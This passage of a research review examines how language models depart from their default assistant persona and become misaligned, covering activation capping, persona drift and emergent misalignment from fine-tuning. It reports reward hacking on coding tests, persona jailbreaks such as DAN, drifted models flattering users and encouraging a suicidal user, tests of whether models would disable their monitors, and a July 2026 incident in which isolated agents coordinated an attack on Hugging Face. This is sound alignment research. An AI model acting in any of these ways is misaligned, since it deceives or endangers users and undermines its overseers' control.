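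variance of distance = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

variance of recorded harm = 1/18 − 1/64 ≈ 0.040

r = 0.021 / √(0.083 × 0.040) ≈ 0.36

The expected correlation is 0.36, close to the lower end of what Lu and colleagues found. The assumptions are too simple for us to judge whether the remaining gap matters, but they show that most of the observed correlation could come from distant characters being more varied.

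The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Openings near the assistant very rarely led to harm, while the amount of harm after distant ones varied widely. Anthropic's summary also describes distant personas as sometimes but not always enabling harm.

The angel's better behavior is unsurprising because its prompt describes a guardian of "pure benevolence", but it still shows that distance from the assistant alone cannot determine harm. Anthropic says that a model that leaves the assistant persona also leaves the safeguards that companies train into it, which is close to the lost-protection explanation.

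The experiment cannot establish that distance from the assistant causes any of the harm, because the role prompt affects both. A demon prompt moves the activations away from the assistant and also tells the model to be demonic. The harmful questions come from the jailbreak dataset, where each one addresses a persona who already does harmful things. A question about "your" ransomware strategies suits a criminal but makes little sense for a bard, so some distant characters may have seemed safe because the questions did not suit them.

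The low rate of harm near the assistant persona is similarly limited as evidence. A prompt to play a reviewer or a consultant gives the model no reason to be malicious, and the model keeps most of its usual manner. The low rate shows that ordinary professional roles are safe, but it doesn't show whether a model with harmful intentions could be at the same position.

It is also unclear how far any of these characters had moved away from the assistant character. *Many Are My Names* used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's features when it answers normally, plays a role and writes a story. Features for the assistant's own traits and identity stayed active during role-play but were absent for characters in stories. The result held in both a Gemma model and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This supports the idea that many prompted characters are shallow roles, which would help explain why the demon's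 behavior depends so much on the request in the prompt.

### Activation capping

Constant steering toward the assistant risks damaging a model's abilities, so Lu and colleagues developed a conditional version called activation capping. It changes an activation only if its projection on the Assistant Axis falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. Suppose the threshold τ is 5. If the projection h·v is 8, then h·v − τ is 3, and the smaller of 3 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change. If the projection is 3, the difference is −2, so the formula adds 2v to h and raises the projection to 5. The cap is therefore a lower limit on how assistant-like the activation can be. The components of h perpendicular to v stay the same.

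To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 answers from their mapping experiments and tried four percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. They describe the 1st percentile as a stricter cap than the 25th, so the percentiles seem to count from the assistant end. If so, and because the chosen value is close to the default assistant's average projection, capping probably adjusts many ordinary answers a little, as well as correcting the unusual ones.

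The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80; capping a single layer was not enough. With these settings, harmful answers to the 1,100 persona-based attacks fell by nearly 60%, although the figure is roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary. Scores did not fall on the four ability tests: instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), mathematics (GSM8k) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). Some settings raised scores slightly. Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the settings, so the reported balance between reducing harm and preserving ability may be somewhat optimistic.

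After a 60% cut, about 26% of the attacks would still work even at the lowest unsteered success rate of 65.3%, compared with at most 4.5% of the same questions without a persona prompt. Position on the axis therefore cannot be the whole explanation, because the capped models stay at or above the assistant's typical position, at least in the capped layers. The remaining harm may come from other layers, from parts of the character at right angles to the axis, or directly from the instructions in the prompt.

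Lu and colleagues also capped activations along the first principal component of persona space, which reduced harm less in both models. Computing that component did not involve the default assistant, so some of the protection may come from whatever distinguishes the default assistant from other sober, professional characters, such as a trained habit of avoiding harm. That would be evidence against an explanation based on distance alone, although the best settings for the two directions also differed.

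The method does not carry over easily to other languages. Yoo and colleagues compared 31 languages in Qwen and found that only English had an average default answer above the English threshold. In the other 30, the cap would change ordinary assistant answers, especially in the languages that are rarest on the web.

### Case studies of drift

Lu and colleagues replayed several conversations with and without capping. In one, a simulated user talks with Qwen about whether AI is conscious. Qwen is cautious at first and says it is not aware in the way the user is. The user keeps insisting that something more is happening, and Qwen's position moves steadily away from the assistant. When the user mentions that relatives are worried, Qwen answers that the user is "touching the edges of something real". It then praises the user as a pioneer and dismisses a relative's concern.

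With capping, and with the same messages from the user, Qwen discussed consciousness more cautiously and encouraged healthier behavior.

The drifted Qwen in this conversation is warm, and the harm comes from its flattery and agreement. The same is true of two other conversations with users in distress, in which Qwen promised to be a user's constant companion and Llama encouraged a user who was considering suicide. Capped versions of both models suggested contact with other people, and the capped Llama recognized the signs of serious distress. The uncapped models gave dangerous replies without playing villains. These conversations are better evidence than the persona attacks that departing from the assistant character can lead to harm, because nobody told the models to be harmful.

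In another case, the user begins with a jailbreak that turns Qwen into a broker of inside information. Qwen moves away from the assistant character and answers several unethical requests. Questions about its invented background push it further away, while requests for explanations bring it back. After enough requests for explanations, it returns to the assistant's range. It then refuses a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs and complies in the other half, so the return restores only part of the protection. The jailbreak prompt is still in the conversation, so the changes in position and behavior both come from the later messages.

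Lu and colleagues selected these conversations as examples, and language models played most of the users. The user's messages stayed fixed during the replays, so a simulated user kept pressing the same argument even after the capped model answered differently. The cases show that drift and harm can occur together, but not how often they do in real use.

### Newer models and longer conversations

Lu and colleagues studied three models, none of which is a frontier model or uses the mixture-of-experts design, common in large models, in which only part of the network processes each token. They also turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. They acknowledge all of these gaps. Measuring activations in the largest commercial models would require access that outside researchers usually lack.

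In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 recent models from ten organizations on a real programming session with 1,242 user turns. They copied the conversation at 12 points, asked each copy a short question unrelated to the task, and discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge rated how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3.

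The real session lowered the rating by at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models. The average change ranged from a drop of 0.83 to a rise of 0.15. After the filler, a model asked for its favorite programming language would say it has no preferences, but after the real session it might choose Python. The shift often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards. Neither the model's family nor its level of reasoning predicted the size of the shift well.

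Ding and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Lu and colleagues, whose coding conversations stayed close to the assistant persona. But Lu and colleagues measured the coding replies themselves, in conversations of at most 15 turns without tools, while Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after thousands of automated steps. A model could write code in the assistant's usual manner and still describe itself more freely when someone changes the subject. Unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that the shift comes from real coding content in general rather than a particular history.

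Ding and colleagues define the shift as a change in style, without assuming that any underlying persona has changed, and it has little to do with malice. They found that it led to longer answers and broken formatting rules. The study extends the evidence that models leave their default manner to newer systems, but it does not test whether the shift is connected with harm in those systems, because none of its tests measured compliance with harmful requests.

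A model can also move in the other direction, out of a character that developers have assigned. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied an agent that runs continuously with a persona in its system prompt. When the prompt was present at every turn, the agent showed no failures in 20 sessions. When the researchers recreated an incident in which the prompt was missing, 37 of 40 sessions had at least one failure, and some agents visibly lost their assigned identity. More repeated exchanges did not make failure more likely. Without the prompt, the persona survived if the previous exchange was a character-rich conversation with a person, but not if it was a single automated "heartbeat" message. As in Lu and colleagues' conversations, recent text strongly influenced which character the model played.

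Some failings seem to involve no movement along the assistant axis. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) examines why models accept wrong answers that a prompt attributes to a trusted source. In five model families, the direction for this deference was almost at right angles to the assistant axis, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.06. Removing the assistant axis had little effect on how often the models accepted the wrong answers. Removing the authority direction, minus any part along the assistant axis, lowered the rate by 14.6 to 52.8 percentage points in the four families where it worked. Excessive trust in a source is a milder fault than those in the jailbreak tests, but it can still lead a model to give people false information while it remains a polite, ordinary assistant.

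## What changes inside a model that narrow training has misaligned

Role prompts, steering and long conversations can move a model away from its default character without changing its weights. Narrow fine-tuning changes the weights, and the model may then misbehave when a user asks an ordinary question with no system prompt. Researchers can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and compare their activations.

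### Features that become more active

Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, because they expected the features behind emergent misalignment to form during pretraining. They applied the same autoencoder to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and searched for the cause of the misalignment in three steps:

- For each latent, they averaged its activity over 44 test prompts in both models and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
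- They ranked the latents by how much their activity had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models. Eight of these had trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code.
- They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents, kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment, and tested those at many strengths. They then selected the ten that caused the most misalignment within the 10% limit on incoherent answers.

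Latents are numbered by how much their activity rose, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise. It had the strongest effect on misalignment, and none of the nine latents ranked above it were among the final ten. A latent's activity can therefore change a lot without mattering for misbehavior.

Wang and colleagues call latent #10 the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as a German pilot in the Second World War joking about shooting at a crowd. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. When the prompt offered one wish, the steered model's answer was unlimited control over the lives of all people. Subtracting the latent from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI reports that the reduction was almost complete in the model trained on insecure code but not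 in the one trained on bad legal advice.

The latent is also very active on jailbreak prompts that assign the model a new, rule-breaking character. A random character prompt had a 96% chance of activating it more than a random harmless instruction, and a 93% chance of activating it more than another type of jailbreak. The character prompts ask the model to stop being the usual assistant and to become someone unscrupulous, so the result fits both the distance reading and the good-versus-bad reading. The comparison did not include prompts for kind or harmless characters, which could have distinguished the two readings.

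The other nine latents relate to styles that are not malicious in themselves. Six relate to sarcasm, understatement or scathing reviews, and three to fiction or first-person narrative. All of them differ from the default assistant's sincere, practical manner, as the distance reading would predict. But Wang and colleagues selected these latents because they cause misalignment, so the list does not show that every sarcastic or fictional voice would do the same.

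Different latents also produced different faults. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm and satire latent caused factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more active sarcasm latents and gave more absurd answers, but models trained on subtly wrong advice had a more active understatement latent and were slightly more misaligned overall.

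### Why training strengthens a villain

A training loss measures how badly a model predicts the answers in its training data, and fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower it. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona and measured its loss on each dataset without any training. The loss fell on all the incorrect-advice datasets and rose on almost all the correct ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore lower the loss by strengthening this existing persona, which also has traits that the fine-tuning data never contained, such as a wish to control people.

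The latent can become more active before misbehavior is visible. When 5% of the training examples contained bad code or bad health advice, the latent's activity rose substantially, but the misalignment score was 0%. Misalignment appeared when bad examples reached 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive in other tests.

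Harmful output can also occur without this change. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave incoherent answers, a few of which counted as misaligned, but the toxic persona latent was not very active in these models. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a different effect.

They also trained OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding it for wrong answers. The original o3-mini often reminded itself that it was answering as ChatGPT. After this training, it referred more often to other characters, including "AntiGPT" and "DAN" (short for "Do Anything Now"), a well-known jailbreak character. In one example, it planned to answer as "ChatGPT representing a bad boy persona". This could mean that the model had switched from the assistant to another character or, since the phrase keeps the name ChatGPT, that the assistant's own traits had changed.

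There is some evidence of similar features outside OpenAI's models. Besides the changes that Vetter and colleagues found in four open models, *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes features that became stronger in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen. The work was done in May 2025, without knowledge of OpenAI's similar results. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report that a persona direction causally mediates emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models, but they describe the misalignment as "method-conditional" in their subtitle.

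### Features that become less active

In a December 2025 OpenAI follow-up to the first study, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most. He numbered them starting from #-1, the latent with the largest fall. He then added each one back to the misaligned models to see whether it restored good behavior.

Several did, and many of the ten most effective relate to answering questions or giving advice, including latents for explanatory content, planning advice and supportive advice between peers. Others are active on formal documents, quotes in official announcements and sad news. Most of these are to be expected in a model trained to give helpful answers, and none corresponds to an especially saintly character.

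Latent #-1 was the most effective. Adding it reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models, while every other restoring latent increased incoherence. Several observations link it to the default assistant:

- It is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is the most active of all the latents.
- It ranks ninth among the latents that are more active when the model answers a question as the assistant than when it answers the same question as a user.
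- Adding it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, while subtracting it makes them creative, abstract and whimsical.

The last observation resembles the effect of the Assistant Axis. Misaligning GPT-4o weakened a feature for the assistant's ordinary manner, and restoring it was enough to remove almost all measured misalignment. This is strong evidence that departure from the default assistant persona contributes to the misalignment.

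A model with a low misalignment score may still give incorrect advice, because a calm answer with a factual mistake might pass the judge. Retraining can also remove most of the broad misalignment while leaving some of the trained habit. When Wang and colleagues continued to train the misaligned insecure-code model on secure code, about 120 examples reduced its misalignment to 0.1% or less. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced misalignment to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the model retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona latent did not return to its original level.

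### Why the asymmetry suggests two causes

Dupré la Tour also subtracted the restoring latents from the original GPT-4o, and for many of the best ones this caused little misbehavior. It should have caused misbehavior if the assistant and the misaligned persona were opposite ends of one line, because weakening the assistant would then strengthen the misaligned persona. The misaligned persona latents could both cause misalignment in the original model and suppress it in the misaligned ones. He describes the misaligned persona features as active drivers of misalignment and the assistant features as protective.

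The earlier formula for a malicious driver m and a protection g, harm = m × (1 − g), produces this pattern. Suppose that the original model has m = 0.02 and g = 0.9, and the misaligned model has m = 0.8 and g = 0.2:

| Intervention | New m and g | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the driver in the original model | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.2% | 8% |
| Remove the protection from the original model | 0.02 and 0 | 0.2% | 2% |
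| Weaken the driver in the misaligned model | 0.02 and 0.2 | 64% | 1.6% |
| Restore the protection in the misaligned model | 0.8 and 0.99 | 64% | 0.8% |

Restoring the protection in the misaligned model almost eliminates harm, but removing it from the original model has little effect, because that model has hardly any malice to suppress. Strengthening the driver has a larger effect, even with the original protection in place.

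The way OpenAI's researchers chose the latents may exaggerate the difference. They selected the drivers for causing misalignment in the original model and the restoring latents for reducing it in the misaligned models, so each group was likely to do well at the task used to select it. The selection cannot explain why the drivers also did well at the other task, but a fairer test would score every latent on both tasks and then look for two groups.

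A threshold could also make a single line appear asymmetric. For example, on a line from misaligned to assistant, the original model might be at +5 and the misaligned model at −1, with misbehavior beginning below 0. A push of 4 toward the assistant would move the misaligned model to +3 and stop its misbehavior, while the opposite push would move the original model only to +1, where it still behaves well. But a push of 4 toward the misaligned persona should then leave the original model unharmed too. The drivers did cause harm, so they would have to push further along the line than the restoring latents do. Dupré la Tour does not report the cosine between latent #-1 and latent #10, which would show how nearly opposite they are. The results fit the two-cause explanation better but do not prove it.

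Training a model to refuse harmful requests seems to provide only part of the protection against misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had never learned to refuse, on bad advice, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. When they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, however, the helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. A helpful-only model still has a trained assistant character that explains things and offers practical advice. Latent #-1 may reflect that character more than a habit of refusal, which would explain why the protection in GPT-4o did not depend on safety training.

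Dupré la Tour speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona suppresses the default one. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning GPT-4o to act as a harmless bard. If latent #-1 became less active while misalignment stayed low, the drop in activity would measure departure from the assistant persona, and harmful behavior would need an additional cause.

### A common shift, and a larger one for the assistant

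Individual features do not show what happens to the model's other characters. In August 2026, researchers on an exploratory project recorded role vectors before and after fine-tuning that misaligned the models. They did this in several families of open models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, where a family is one original model and the copies fine-tuned from it. The models in each family had between 48 and 200 roles in common. The researchers also included a fine-tuned model that stayed aligned and coherent, and another that became incoherent without becoming misaligned.

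Let Δᵣ be the change in the vector for role r, and let a be a vector of length 1 along the original model's Assistant Axis, which points toward the default assistant. The researchers measured:

movement of role r along the axis = Δᵣ·a

excess of role r = Δᵣ·a − median movement of all roles

If a typical role moves by −2 and the assistant by −5, the assistant's excess is −3, meaning it moved away from the assistant end by 3 more than the typical role did.

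The role vectors mostly moved in one common direction. Every role's shift had a positive cosine with the average shift, which accounted for far more of the movement than the roughly 1% expected from random directions. The aligned control also showed a common shift, so this is a general effect of narrow fine-tuning and does not by itself indicate misalignment. It may partly reflect ordinary changes in tone, length or format.

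The assistant's excess was more informative, since in every family, models with a more negative assistant excess gave misaligned answers more often. The excess for the default, with no role assigned, had a correlation of 0.96 with the assistant's. This supports the idea that misalignment involves the usual character moving away from its place among the others, in addition to any change that affects all of them.

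Each family has only three to five fine-tuned models. If excess and misalignment were unrelated, three models would fall in the predicted order one time in six, and four models one time in 24. The researchers considered only the Qwen family large enough for a significance test. When they recalculated the excess with random halves of the roles, the order within families kept the same direction in 99.9% of cases, so the choice of roles matters little, but this doesn't make up for the small number of models.

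Fine-tuning could also move the default assistant further than other roles by reducing the contrast between the model's characters, without the model adopting a new one. The default assistant starts near one extreme of the axis, so compressing the axis moves it more than most roles. If the default is at 10, a typical role is at 0 and fine-tuning shrinks every position by 10%, the default moves to 9 while the typical role stays at 0. Comparing the assistant with roles that started nearby, such as consultant or reviewer, would help rule this out.

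As a causal test, steering against the common shift reduced misalignment across the Qwen family but not in Llama. In Llama, the common shift did not point along the contrast between misaligned and aligned answers, so reversing it did not address the misbehavior. The shift also pointed toward an evil role in Qwen but not consistently in the other families, so what it contains depends on the model.

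Steering against the default assistant's extra movement also helped, but less than steering against the common shift. This counts against the distance reading, because reversing the assistant's departure should have helped more if that departure were the main cause of misalignment. The result fits better with a mixed explanation in which the common shift carries some of the harmful content, at least in Qwen.

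The average rate of misaligned answers across roles did not track how misaligned the model was by default. If fine-tuning had made every role equally worse, the two should have risen together. But role prompts also affect behavior, so a weak relationship does not show that fine-tuning left the other roles unaffected.

### Do the characters become more or less varied?

Adding the same vector to every character's representation doesn't change the differences between characters, but fine-tuning may also change those differences. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that the model loses some of its ability to represent distinct characters and keep them consistent. They contrast this with a shift in which the assistant becomes a darker character while the model's other characters remain intact, and they accept that both could happen at once.

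Their first evidence comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 scored items about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models to answer as 100 different characters, ten times per item, on a scale from 0 to 5. They tested each model in its original form, after fine-tuning on insecure code, and, as a control, after fine-tuning on secure code. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at 0 or 5 rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, and to 48% after training on secure code.

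Answers also became less consistent when the same character answered the same question again. Costa and Vicente measure this stability as the inverse of the average standard deviation across repetitions. It fell by 75% on average after insecure-code training and by 60% after secure-code training, so most of the loss came with fine-tuning in general. But unstable answers varied more in the insecure-code models, where 49 to 74% of them varied by two or more points. In the secure-code models, they usually varied by one.

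A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain these changes. Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable drop on a test of general knowledge, and in a simple task of looking up numbers in a table, every version of GPT-4o answered all 300 questions correctly.

When the original models played eight villains, including a corrupt gang enforcer and a cult lieutenant, they gave low ratings to care and fairness. With no role prompt, the models trained on insecure code kept their high ratings for care and fairness, and most also raised their ratings for the other moral foundations. The misaligned models' default character therefore does not answer like any of these villains, which counts against the simplest version of the good-versus-bad reading. But a model that has become more inclined to agree with every statement would produce the same ratings, and a malicious character could lie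 about its values.

To see whether the internal map of characters had changed, Costa and Vicente measured a participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry most of the variation among a set of vectors:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one principal component. Two components with variances of 4 and 4 give 64/32 = 2, while variances of 7 and 1 give 64/50 = 1.28, because most of the variation lies along one direction. The ratio stays the same if every character moves by the same amount or if all the distances grow by the same factor.

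They calculated the ratio for 1,000 characters in Qwen3-235B. At the last layer, the insecure-code model's ratio was 10.5% below the original model's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the secure-code model's. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned models differed by only about half a percentage point. The evidence for collapse is therefore concentrated in the final layers.

The August 2026 project reached the opposite conclusion. The participation ratio and two other measures of dimension rose in every fine-tuned model, including the controls. The two studies differed in several ways:

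| | August 2026 project | Costa and Vicente |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Several families, including Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-235B |
| Characters | 48 to 200 roles per family | 1,000 short character descriptions |
| Activations | Average over the answers the model wrote in character | Last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything |
| Result | More dimensions, in controls too | Fewer dimensions, mainly in the final layers |

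The choice of activations could account for much of the conflict. Answers differ in content and wording as well as in character, and if fine-tuning makes them more erratic, activations averaged over them will contain more random variation. For example, four components with a variance of 10 each give a participation ratio of 4. Adding 100 random components with a variance of 0.1 each raises the ratio to 50²/401 ≈ 6.2, although the differences between the characters are unchanged. Measurements taken at the end of a fixed prompt avoid this noise because the model has not yet written an answer.

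Those measurements are hard to interpret because the model uses the final layer's activations at the last prompt token to choose its first word. If a fine-tuned model tends to begin its replies the same way for every character, these activations will become more alike, even if the model still distinguishes the characters at earlier layers. This would explain why the loss of dimensions is clearest at the end of the network.

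Damage from fine-tuning makes the Qwen3 result harder to interpret. The model's coherence score on open-ended questions fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 51.2 after insecure-code training and 45.6 after secure-code training. Costa and Vicente excluded DeepSeek-V3.1 because both fine-tuned versions answered most questions with code and lost much of their coherence. An earlier abstract for *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* had included it among the four models tested. Qwen3's secure-code control was less damaged than DeepSeek's but still far from intact. Each condition also had only one training run, so the 7-point difference could partly reflect chance differences between runs.

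The two studies have no models in common, so differences between the models may matter too. Neither result yet links misalignment to a particular change in the number of dimensions, because the expansion also occurred in aligned models and the collapse comes from a single model whose control was also impaired.

Aneja, Mittal and colleagues report a third outcome in *Intrinsic Guardrails*. They mapped personality traits, including the Big Five, evil and sycophancy, and found that the geometry of these traits was highly stable between aligned models and their corrupted versions. This stability is compatible with a common shift of all the characters, and perhaps with modest changes in dimension, because the main relationships between traits could persist through both.

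Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by measuring the same fine-tuned models in both ways, over several training runs and with controls of similar coherence. Costa and Vicente also propose a causal test: train a model on harmful data while adding a second objective that keeps its in-character answers close to the original model's. If the default assistant still became misaligned while the other characters stayed distinct and consistent, collapse would not be necessary for misalignment.

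## Harm within the assistant's character and harmlessness outside it

The two readings of the misbehavior direction make opposite predictions about models that do harm while still presenting themselves as the ordinary assistant, and about models that have lost the assistant's manner without becoming dangerous. Researchers have produced both kinds by fine-tuning. Most of these experiments recorded only what the models wrote, so they can show that harmful behavior and departure from the assistant persona can each occur without the other, but not where the models' activations lie along the direction.

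### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Weckauff and colleagues looked for mismatches between how a model behaves and how it describes itself. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code and on bad advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security. They asked each copy 350 questions about stereotypes, sensitive social topics and dangerous advice, ten times each. GPT-4o mini rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and a question counted as harmful if any of its ten answers scored above 3.

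Each copy also read descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and picked the one whose values and typical behavior were more like its own. In another test, it saw its own answer to a question next to an invented one and picked the answer it would be more likely to give. Weckauff and colleagues repeated both tests with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training data | Qwen: questions with a harmful answer | Qwen: picked the misaligned description | Llama: picked the misaligned description | Llama: picked its own harmful answers |
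|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% | 41% |

The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice also gave harmful answers but almost always identified with the aligned system.

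The harm figures overstate how often a single answer was harmful. If every answer had the same chance p of being harmful, then:

share of questions with a harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A p of only 10% gives 65%, the figure for insecure code, and a model that misbehaves one time in ten could fairly call itself mostly aligned. But the same formula gives a p of about 22% for the legal model and 30% for the security model, compared with 18 to 23% for the models that called themselves misaligned. These are minimum values, since the average p must be higher if some questions produce harmful answers more often than others. A lower rate of harm therefore probably doesn't explain why the legal and security models described themselves as aligned.

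The test with pairs of answers adds less than it seems to, because each pair contained one of the model's own answers and an invented one, and exactly one of the two was harmless. A model that simply prefers harmless answers would pick its own when it was harmless and reject it when it was harmful, without recognizing anything. The Qwen model trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful, so it usually chose the harmless answer in both cases. Like the other test, this one measures which kind of behavior a model endorses.

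Neither test shows that any of these models stopped being an AI assistant. One of the misaligned descriptions, for example, is of an AI assistant that considers gender equality unnecessary, so a model that picks it is describing a bad assistant rather than a different kind of character.

The legal and security models are the best behavioral evidence for the good-versus-bad reading, because they do harm while still identifying as aligned assistants. Their harm directions resemble that of the medical model, which calls itself misaligned. If the shared direction measured loss of the assistant's identity, their directions should have differed more from the medical model's. But a model could keep the assistant's identity and lose its manner, and a deceptive character would also claim to be aligned. Weckauff and colleagues did not project the answers onto the Assistant Axis. If that projection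 placed the legal model's harmful answers close to the original default, distance from the default could not explain the harm.

Other evidence suggests that models trained on insecure code keep much of the assistant's identity. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times. They counted how many answers named the right model or developer and how many distinct kinds of answer there were. The original models gave one or two kinds. Most of the misaligned models gave many more and often misidentified themselves, but GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code answered much as it had before. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code also typically refuse explicitly harmful requests, as the default assistant does.

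However, when Tagade and colleagues told the insecure-code model to respond in a Python string, its answers about its identity became unstable too. The model may act as the ordinary assistant in most conversations and as a different character when a prompt resembles its training data. Its harmful answers could then occur when it departs from the assistant persona, as the distance reading predicts, even if it answers plain questions about its identity normally. Comparing a single model's harmful and harmless answers on the Assistant Axis would test this. An average over all its answers could hide the difference.

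The training method also matters. Nadaf describes a result from Drake and Eberstadt in which training on insecure code activated the misalignment persona when they used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to a model's weights. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, did not activate the persona on the same data, and it moved the activations the opposite way along the persona axis. Weckauff and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, as did Tagade and colleagues for their open models, so the identities they found may not appear in fully fine-tuned models.

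It may also be possible to stop training before the broader change occurs. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. It also finds that models learn the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and that in most cases stopping early avoided the broad misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. If the task is writing insecure code, a model stopped at that stage has a harmful habit but is otherwise the usual assistant. Measuring its activations would show whether the misbehavior direction responds to a narrow bad habit.

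### Misbehavior that chat questions miss

A model can also learn to cheat without sounding different in conversation. In reward hacking, a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its training is scored, without doing what the developers wanted. Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests, and it became more deceptive but gave no misaligned answers to the main chat questions. They think the increased activity of its toxic persona latent might serve as an early warning.

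That increase seems to favor the good-versus-bad reading, but the same latent also responds to prompts that tell a model to drop its usual persona. Measuring latent #-1, the feature linked to the default assistant, in the reward-hacking model would show whether the assistant persona had also weakened.

Some misbehavior is easier to see when a model has to decide how to act than when it answers a general question. MacDiarmid and colleagues designed tests of this kind for a 2025 paper on reward hacking in production training, and Tagade and colleagues reused two of them. One tests whether a model would disable or undermine the systems that monitor it, and the other tests whether it would frame a human colleague to gain more control over company resources. The model gets a scenario but no tools, so the tests measure only what it is willing to do.

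Tagade and colleagues trained the original GPT-4.1 on statements that a misaligned GPT-4.1 had made about itself. The new model was slightly more misaligned overall than the one that had made the statements because it behaved worse in agent scenarios, though its verbal misalignment was lower. Training on statements from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. A low misalignment score on chat questions therefore doesn't show that a model's character is unchanged, and studies that compare harm with distance from the assistant persona only in chat could miss harm that occurs close to the assistant's usual manner.

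An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to apply either reading to real agents. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were inclined to help their "peers". This could be an assistant's diligence and cooperativeness applied to a harmful goal, or a new character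 that belonged to a collective. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt is chief scientist, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal OpenAI model. The investigators worked mainly from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They list no activation readings, so the report cannot show how far the agents were from the default assistant.

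### Sycophancy with and without drift

Developers train the assistant to be supportive and agreeable, and sycophancy, such as accepting a user's mistake or praising a weak essay, could be those traits taken too far. The flattery in Lu and colleagues' drift case studies was different because it came after Qwen had moved far from the assistant persona. The term "sycophancy" may therefore cover two behaviors that depart from the default in opposite directions.

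Suppose the default assistant is at 10 on the Assistant Axis and the average played character is at 0. An overly agreeable assistant might be at 12, and a model that has drifted into the role of a devoted companion at 4, so their positions relative to the default are +2 and −6. A sycophancy vector built from equal numbers of both kinds of answer would have a component of −2 along the axis, which describes neither. Activation capping with a threshold of 9 would move the companion up to 9 but leave the overly agreeable assistant unchanged, because the cap only limits movement away from the assistant end.

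No direct measurement shows which kind is more common, but related behaviors seem to have little to do with the axis. Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that the directions for refusal and for a compliant persona were nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis in two small models, with absolute cosines of at most 0.13. Deference to trusted sources was also almost unrelated to the axis in five model families.

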